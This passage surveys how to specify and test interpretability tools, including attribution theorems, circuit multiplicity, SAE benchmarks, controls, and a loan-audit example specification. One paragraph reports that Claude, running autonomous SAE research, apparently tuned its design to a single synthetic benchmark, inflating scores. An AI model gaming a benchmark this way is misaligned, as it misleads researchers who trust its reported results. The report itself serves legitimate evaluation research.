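A new tool can sometimes inherit a guarantee from another method. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) describes DictXAI, which uses a dictionary of recognisable patterns, such as waveforms in a heart recording. It writes the input as a sum of dictionary entries plus a remainder, then applies an ordinary attribution method to these pieces. If that method's scores add up to the output, so do the scores of the pieces. But the remainder also gets a score, so the total can be exact even when the recognisable patterns explain very little.

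Schnake and colleagues also prove a form of stability. If the model's gradient changes smoothly with the input, so does the model's derivative with respect to each entry's strength. This extends to the scores only if the same entries stay active. If a dictionary contains two almost identical entries, a tiny change in the input can switch which one is active and move all the credit to it. A builder who wants stable scores therefore has an extra reason to prohibit near-duplicates.

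### One word for several properties

The word "completeness" appears in nearly every column of the table, with a different meaning each time.

| Where people use it | What "complete" means |
|---|---|
| Attributions | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output (efficiency) |
| Rankings of inputs, in Caraker and colleagues | The ranking has no ties |
| Sets of named concepts | The concepts preserve the model's accuracy |
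| Dictionaries, in Zhang and Wang | Every concept has a latent |
| Circuits | The circuit includes every component that contributes |
| The 2-SAT neurons, in Palumbo and colleagues | The neuron descriptions together solve every problem correctly |

A report that gives kilograms and pounds 0.5 each is complete in the first sense and incomplete in the second.

The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies. It usually means agreement with the model, but Schnake and colleagues include stability under small changes to the input. These two requirements can conflict. If a lender's model refuses applicants at 19.9 points and accepts them at 20, an explanation that agrees with the model has to change sharply between those scores, so it can't be stable there.

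Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three meanings of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. The choice of meaning can reverse a comparison. In the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, the combined set is simpler if we count active latents. But naming the object takes the same number of bits with either set ($\log_2 100 = \log_2 10 + \log_2 10 \approx 6.6$), and the separate set's dictionary is five times smaller, so the separate set is simpler when measured in bits.

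### Efficient, additive and still uninformative

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the best-known conflict between requirements, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They consider a user who reads an attribution and draws a conclusion about the model's behaviour near one case, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't, each for the least favourable model. For any attribution method that is efficient and additive (their words are "complete" and "linear"),

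$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip also achieves 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem makes three main assumptions, stated here informally:

- The question concerns changes within some neighbourhood of the case.
- The possible models include ones with either behaviour in that neighbourhood, and they can bend freely outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
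- The baseline isn't confined to the neighbourhood.

Two models with one input show why. The baseline is 0 and the case is $x = 1$. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Efficiency gives the input a score of 1 in both models, but a slightly higher $x$ raises the first output and lowers the second. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "rising" with probability $p$. The answer is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1 - p$ for the second, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The problem remains with any number of inputs, because Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley score each input separately when the model is a sum of such functions, one per input.

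SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore can't guarantee an answer to a refused applicant who asks which way to change an input, or to a developer who asks whether the model would react to a small change in a suspicious input. Both methods still satisfy their own axioms, and the conflict arises only when someone also requires scores to reveal local behaviour. It disappears if the model is known to be simple. The loan formula, for example, is a weighted sum, so a score measured from zero has a definite relation to the effect of changing an input.

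The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may bend less than the models in the proof. But a builder would have to test that for the particular network, and the obvious test is to change the input and rerun the model, which answers the user's question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly. Two runs per input are enough to try one step up and one step down, but trying every combination of changes soon becomes impractical.

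Stability can conflict with usefulness in a similar way. Suppose a model accepts a machine part if a measurement $x$ is at most −1 or at least 1, and a workshop can shift $x$ by up to 1. The score should be negative when lowering $x$ would get the part accepted and positive when raising it would. Only lowering works just below zero and only raising works just above it, so a score that changes smoothly must be zero at $x = 0$. There it indicates neither direction, even though both would work. A list of acceptable changes, like the one for the loan applicant, avoids the problem because it can include both.

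### Thresholds and nested concepts

If the builder tolerates no error, some circuit always meets all three criteria for circuits (faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality), although Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe them as in tension. To construct one, the builder starts with the whole model and keeps deleting any component whose removal never changes the result, whatever else is missing. Each deletion preserves faithfulness and completeness, and the circuit is minimal once no such component remains.

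The requirements conflict because of their tolerances. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.01 to the logit difference, minimality requires each head in the circuit to change the result by at least 0.05, and the circuit's logit difference has to be within 0.5 of the model's. Every circuit that contains a head fails minimality, and the empty circuit is off by 1, so no circuit meets both requirements. The builder therefore has to set the two thresholds together, or allow the tool to report "many small contributions" instead of a circuit.

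Nested concepts such as "animal" and "dog" are the hard case for requiring "one unit per concept" in a dictionary. The dictionary can meet this requirement if each latent fires exactly when its concept is present. A text about a dog then activates both latents, and each concept still has its own. A passage about ten objects, each described at four levels from "corgi" to "animal", needs 40 active latents, so the limit on active latents has to allow for the depth of the hierarchy.

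The answer changes if a latent only has to fire within a concept, not on every instance of it. The dog latent then fails monosemanticity because it counts as representing both "dog" and "animal", while an animal latent that no longer fires on dogs because of absorption passes. Zhang and Wang partly avoid this problem by defining monosemanticity for a set of concepts at one chosen level of detail. Their definition is consistent, but it leaves out users who need two levels at once.

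Their measure of redundancy has trouble with siblings too. In the earlier model of fruit, each kind has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared part. The cosine similarity between two kinds is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha^2},$$

which is 0.8 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Separate latents for apples and bananas would therefore count as near-duplicates at the threshold of 0.7. They would also fire on different texts while writing similar directions, exactly like the latents for "the" and "whose". Geometry can't distinguish a concept sharded by context from a family of legitimate concepts. The builder has to decide first whether "apple" is on the list.

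### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Consistent requirements may still allow several answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two groups of researchers who explained the same small model with incompatible mechanisms, and neither explanation was obviously invalid.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways:

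- **Circuit first.** They kept every circuit that computed XOR perfectly alone, then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swapped activations as the gates would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

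One circuit can be interpreted in two ways. For example, let $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ and $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5)$, and let the output be $3n_1 - 4n_2$.

| Inputs | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR is "OR but not AND", and two readings of $n_1$ and $n_2$ fit every row. In the first, $n_1$ is OR, counting any value above 0 as true, and $n_2$ is AND, counting only values above 1 as true. The second swaps the thresholds, so that $n_1$ is AND and $n_2$ is OR.

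We can tell the two readings apart by swapping activations. If we copy $n_1 = 2$ from the last row into the middle row, the output becomes $6 - 2 = 4$, which counts as 1. The first reading predicts 1, since OR is still true and AND is still false. The second predicts 0, because AND is now true. This intervention is enough here, but all 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had passed intervention tests.

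The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the other search. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

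These counts exaggerate the disagreement because a circuit can include or omit a connection that does nothing. Six such connections make one circuit count as 64. A minimality requirement would remove these duplicates but not the conflict between two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the multiplicity of explanations to two sources that need different remedies. For probes, attributions and SAEs, the main source is underspecification, meaning that many explanations fit the data, and limiting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. For circuit methods, the main source is overdetermination, meaning that more than one mechanism would be enough to produce the behavior, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. More targeted interventions help with this,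 but they can't single out one mechanism if the model contains two.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common in language models when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. A builder could therefore require a tool to return a single circuit for high-confidence answers and a list of alternatives for the rest.

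### One task, thousands of reasonable settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined what happens when two competent analysts use the same tool with different settings. It varied seven choices for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, including the ablation method, the metric and the prompts, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the model responsible and the size of the circuit.

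Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited a large circuit in the early layers and came from 41.1% of combinations. The next most common credited a small circuit in the late layers and came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and over a quarter had 10,000. A 10-connection circuit can contain at most 0.1% of the connections in a 10,000-connection circuit, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of the total. The metrics also differ, since one measures what breaks without the circuit and another measures what survives with only the circuit. When Mahale held the metric fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. When the statement named only the layers and the comparison held size fixed, 27.1%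 disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The 27.1% figure is the fairest estimate of the problem, but it is still too high for an audit and comes from one task in one small model.

Different circuits might also be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs while keeping the task the same produced different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. Mahale applied that paper's measures to circuits found by different methods and got the opposite result. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. The two results are compatible because varying the inputs and varying the method are different tests, so a builder should run both.

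### Are prediction and control enough?

Perhaps we shouldn't require an explanation to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict what the model does or help people control it. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but predict the same motions.

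This is convincing as long as the rival reports agree on everything the user will use them for. Someone who wants only the XOR network's output can use either reading of its neurons, but someone who plans to edit a neuron can't, because the readings predict different results from the edit. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas rival circuits have agreed only on the tests people have run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours the pragmatic view, but warns that explanations which fit the same data equally well can disagree without limit on new data.

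A weaker requirement than uniqueness is that any two reports that pass the tests must give the same answers to a given list of questions. To check this, the builder runs the tool under several reasonable settings and compares the answers. Where they differ, the builder performs the intervention in question on the model and adds it to the tests. A reported claim such as "the early layers are responsible" needs more care, because someone must specify what follows from it before it can predict anything.

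Mahale proposes a simpler rule for such statements: at least a set share of the reasonable settings, for example 80%, must produce the most common one. The rule is easy to apply and would expose a claim that changes with the settings. It doesn't test whether the claim is true, so a tool that always answered "early layers" would score 100%.

The wording of a tool's report also matters. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example proves that some small circuit is enough, while proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out all the smaller ones. GPT-2 small has 497,784 possible circuits of one to three attention heads. Unless the tool has checked them, the specification should allow it to report "a circuit" but not "the smallest circuit".

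## Testing a tool against its requirements

To test a requirement, the builder needs a case whose right answer they know before running the tool. Suppose a dictionary must report both "animal" and "dog" on a text about a dog. The builder can generate activations from two chosen directions, one for each concept, train the dictionary on the activations alone, and count how often both latents fire when both concepts are present. They also need a pass mark, fixed in advance, and a control case in which the tool should report nothing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's internals is testable only if some result could disprove it.

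The known answer also has to concern what the tool is meant to report. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the inputs that determine the label in the data from those that affect the model's output. In the earlier blood pressure example, a test based only on how the data arose would penalise an attribution for correctly showing that the model uses age.

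### Planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a large test of this kind for SAEs. They planted 16,384 true features as directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. An SAE sees only the activations that the features add up to. Generating one activation takes four steps:

1. **Correlation.** Draw a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature, with correlations between the numbers. Feature $i$ switches on if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its base rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Features with positively correlated numbers then tend to switch on together.
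2. **Hierarchy.** Switch off any feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random. There are 128 trees, each with a root and three further levels in which every parent has four children. That makes $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.
3. **Strength.** Draw a strength for each feature that is still on, and scale each child's strength with its parent's.
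4. **Sum.** Multiply each direction by its strength and add them up, together with a fixed offset.

The base rates range from 0.05% to 40%, and about 34 features are on at a time. At the standard settings, the numbers for two features are typically only weakly correlated, at about 0.05 (positive or negative), compared with 0.8 for harmful requests and alarming words in the earlier example. A good score on this benchmark is therefore little evidence that a tool can separate concepts that nearly always occur together.

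Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features, using each at most once, and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the true feature that its direction matches best:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and the recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires.

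The absorbing dictionary from the animal example has perfect reconstruction, but these scores detect the absorption. Its directions $a$ and $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ give an MCC of only $(1 + 0.71)/2 = 0.85$. The animal latent fires only on animal texts, but not on the dog texts, which are a third of them, so $P = 1$, $R = 2/3$ and $F_1 = 0.8$.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to recover them was present. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their recovery got worse.

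The share of planted features a tool recovers depends heavily on what the builder plants. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered 7% to 9% of them, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, recovered only 3 features. A builder who had tested only equally common features would have wrongly concluded that TopK recovers nearly all features.

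*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post on LessWrong, describes how a researcher left Anthropic's model Claude to redesign the SAE in a loop. Claude raised F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Even fitting the decoder to the true activations gave an MCC of only about 0.87 with 4,096 latents. But the researcher suspected that Claude had tuned the design to the benchmark's one synthetic model, and early trials on language models were inconclusive. A builder can guard against such tuning by holding back a second synthetic model with different settings and testing on it only once.

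*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that gains on synthetic data can carry over to a real model. The paper's design has no trained encoder. It repeatedly adjusts all the latents for each input, so when one latent explains the input well, there is less reason to activate others that overlap with it. This improved recovery on SynthSAEBench data. The design also beat the other SAEs tested on Gemma 2 2B, both at detecting labelled concepts and on the RAVEL swap test.

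### What planted data assume

The absorbing dictionary scores lower because SynthSAEBench counts a parent feature as present whenever its child is, so the correct report on a text about a dog is both "animal" and "dog". A builder who wants only "dog" reported would consider the same dictionary correct and would need a different scoring rule.

A latent for "red square" counts as a mistake only if the builder planted colour and shape as separate features. Data with planted features can show whether a tool meets a requirement, but the builder has to choose the requirement first.

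Tests with planted features also omit any kind of feature their designers didn't think to include. Every true feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction, so a tool could do well there and still fail on concepts that need two dimensions, such as the days of the week. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend the benchmark as a minimum standard, because they expect that a design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

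### Which metrics track recovery

Nobody can compute MCC or F1 on a real language model, so researchers use substitute metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of them from SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench activations, built a synthetic version of each metric where possible, and compared its ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC and F1. Chanin also reran the metrics on one SAE with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied.

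| Metric | What it rewards | Rank correlation with MCC | Typical variation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A few latents are enough to detect a concept | 0.48 to 0.87 | About 1% or less |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing one class's latents damages only that class's probe | −0.03 at the standard setting | 3% to 39% |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a misleading cue's latents corrects a biased probe | 0.65 at the standard setting, −0.64 when removing 500 latents | 3% to 6% |
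| Automated interpretation | A language model's description predicts when a latent fires | Not testable, because it needs real text | 0.5% |
| RAVEL | Swapping latents changes one attribute and not others | Not testable, because it needs a real model | 0.2% for the combined score |

Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR at all. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as reconstruction improved in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. SCR also ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features and their exact activations, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Any builder who has data with planted features can repeat this second check by scoring the correct answer and seeing whether a wrong one scores higher.

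The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Its scores barely changed between reruns and clearly separated very different SAEs. But the comparison with planted features tested sparse probing on synthetic tasks, so it is only indirect evidence for sae-probes. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

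Small improvements are even harder to measure. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished between four variants of the Matryoshka design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Most of the scores that best separate similar SAEs can therefore improve while recovery gets worse, as happened with matching pursuit.

### Board games

Models trained on records of board games are a test case between synthetic activations and ordinary language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used one model trained on chess moves and another trained on Othello moves. The models receive only the list of moves, but the position can be worked out from that list, so it is known whether a statement such as "there is a knight on f3" is true.

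The paper scores a dictionary in two ways. Coverage is the best F1 score that any latent achieves for each property, averaged across properties. Board reconstruction predicts a property whenever a latent that is at least 95% precise for it fires, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

| Tool | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
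| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Latents that represent combinations of pieces may explain much of the gap between coverage and reconstruction. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the boards with a knight on f3, depending on where the other pieces are. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is 0.4 and coverage is poor. Together they identify every board with that knight, so reconstruction is perfect. Reconstruction is therefore the better metric if combined latents are acceptable, but a requirement for one latent per piece calls for coverage.

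Researchers still have to choose the list of properties. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually represented the board relative to the player about to move ("my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned"). They therefore took activations only just before White's move, when the two descriptions agree. Otherwise an SAE could have scored lower for representing the board as the model does. Even the right list covers only concepts people already know. A latent that accurately detects a knight also may not affect the model's next move.

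### Supervised dictionaries

For ordinary language, a researcher can build a good dictionary by hand for one task and use it as a yardstick. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work on the circuit had shown that three attributes matter: the name that answers the question, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction by averaging. The direction for "the answer is Mary", for instance, is

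$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[h].$$

In one test, researchers tried to change a model's answer from John to Mary by subtracting John's direction from the activations and adding Mary's. They then checked whether the model gave the same next word as it did with activations from a prompt that had Mary in John's place. This comparison provides a known right answer for the edit without assuming that the model stores each attribute as a single latent.

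An SAE may represent John with different latents in different contexts, so Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which latents to swap. Swapping enough of the activation would always work, so they also measured how much of it each edit removed. In the red-square example, changing red to blue removes half of the activation if the dictionary has separate latents for "red" and "square", and all of it if it has a single latent for "red square". The test therefore favors the dictionary with separate latents, which suits a user who wants to edit one attribute at a time.

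The original SAE design, trained on prompts from the task, preserved the model's performance well when its reconstructions replaced the real activations. It was much worse than the supervised dictionary for editing, but newer designs, especially TopK, came close. SAEs trained on general text did worse on both tests. An SAE whose directions were kept at their random starting values was also much worse for editing, so training the directions had helped.

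The benchmark is reliable only if its three attributes are well chosen. Finding them took a detailed study of the circuit, and the prompts follow a fixed template. A developer without such a study could still test one or two attributes at a single layer, as Makelov and colleagues did for two other tasks, but success there wouldn't show that the tool works on open-ended text.

### Cases where the tool should find nothing

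A tool that explains what a model has learned should produce a different result when the model has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for saliency maps by comparing a trained network with one whose weights were random. A map that only outlines the object in a photograph may look convincing, but it will look much the same for both networks, so it gives no information about what the trained network learned.

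In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights, then scored a sample of latents by automated interpretation. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar. The scores fell close to chance when the input vectors were random noise, so they did carry some information.

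It probably detected word identity. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but not in random models. A requirement on descriptions should therefore exclude latents that a list of words would describe equally well.

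Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page reports that SAEs on trained models generally scored significantly higher than SAEs on random models, and the difference was huge in the board games. A builder should run the random-model control on each metric separately, instead of assuming that SAEs as a whole pass or fail.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the model. They froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values and trained the rest on real activations. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But one of the three versions was far from random, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can therefore end up with a similarity of 0.6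 to it. The versions with completely frozen parts are the fairer control.

Controls also give the false-positive rate of a tool that searches a long list. If the tool tests 1,000 concepts and each has a 1% chance of appearing by accident, a report will contain ten false concepts on average. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of methods for auditing language models, measures this rate by rebuilding data from real model answers with no interactions planted, so every interaction a method flags is a false alarm. A tool can pass a control like this and still give an incorrect report. For example, a latent for animals that misses dogs would disappear in a random model, just as an accurate one would.

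### An illustrative specification

The lender, concepts and pass marks in the example specification below are invented. An auditor wants to know which internal concepts led a language model to rate a loan application as high risk, so they can decide which ones to investigate.

The rating is the logit for "high" minus the logit for "low", and the estimand is a concept's effect on that rating. The tool replaces the part of the activations that represents the concept, everywhere it occurs in the model, with its value from a matched application without the concept. The effect is how far the rating falls after this replacement.

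The tool's report lists concepts and their effects, the layers the tool examined, and how much of the rating the tool couldn't explain. The last item matters because the model may use something nobody named, such as the applicant's writing style.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) provide a template for building test models. They trained 720 language models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules over ten named fields, and kept only models that had learned their rule with over 95% accuracy. An agent then had to predict a model's decisions from ten examples plus the output of one interpretability tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully,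 asking them worked at least as well as any tool.

The lender's rules need graded effects, so the builder draws each training label at random with log-odds set by the rule, for example

$$\log\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{low})} = -2 + 1.5\,m + 1.0\,b,$$

where $m$ is 1 for an applicant with missed payments and $b$ is 1 for one with debts. A model that learns the rule will have a rating equal to the right-hand side, so the correct effect of missed payments is 1.5. The builder trains 20 models on each rule and keeps only those whose ratings match it.

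| Case | Required output | Reason | Test | Pass mark | Output if undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two inputs that always agree:** yearly and monthly salary | One effect for "salary", plus the figure the model reads | The auditor asks about this model, and splitting the effect could hide it | Train on applications whose two figures conflict, with a rule that uses one; test where they agree | Right figure for 19 of 20 models; effect within 0.2 | "Salary mattered; figure unknown" |
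| **Two components, either of which suffices:** two heads carry "missed payments" | The concept once, with its full effect, and both heads marked "either is enough" | Removing one head at a time would make the concept seem irrelevant | Small hand-built networks with OR, AND and additive pairs of heads | Right label for every pair | "Missed payments mattered; there may be further backups" |
| **General and specific:** "debt" and "payday loan" | "Debt", with "payday loan" beneath it and any extra effect shown there | A search for debt must find payday loans | One rule that treats all debts alike and one that adds 1.0 for payday loans | "Debt" on 99% of payday-loan applications; extra effect within 0.2 | "Debt mattered; effect of its type unknown" |
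| **Concepts that occur together:** "self-employed" and "first-time borrower" | An effect for each, plus a joint entry for any effect that only the combination has | The auditor needs to know what would happen if one of them changed | One additive rule and one that counts only the combination | Right form on 95% of applications | Both descriptions, marked as alternatives |

The last row calculates the interaction between the two concepts from four matched applications, one for each combination, as with colour and shape. The specification calls for measuring the interaction on the final rating because that is what the auditor is asking about, even though the model might read the two concepts separately in earlier layers.

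The pass marks determine how much test data the builder needs. A tool that is right exactly 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 299 independent cases ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$). To show with 95% confidence that the tool finds "debt" on more than 99% of payday-loan applications, the builder therefore needs at least 299 such applications with no misses, or a larger set with a few misses allowed. "Undecided" counts as a failure on these test models, because otherwise a tool could pass by always answering "undecided".

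For the control, the builder trains another 20 models on labels decided by coin flips. These models should rate every application the same, so any concept the tool reports is a false alarm. The tool must report no concepts on at least 95% of applications.

Finally, the builder tries the tool on the lender's own model, whose rule nobody knows. For each of 200 applications, the tool predicts how the rating would change if a given fact were different. The builder then changes that fact in the application and measures how the rating changes. The prediction must fall within 0.3 of the actual change for at least 180 applications. The tool must also predict these changes better than an auditor who only queries the model, using the same number of queries. If the tool fails only on combinations of concepts, the lender could still use it for single concepts, provided its reports leave out the joint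 entries and warn that joint effects may exist.
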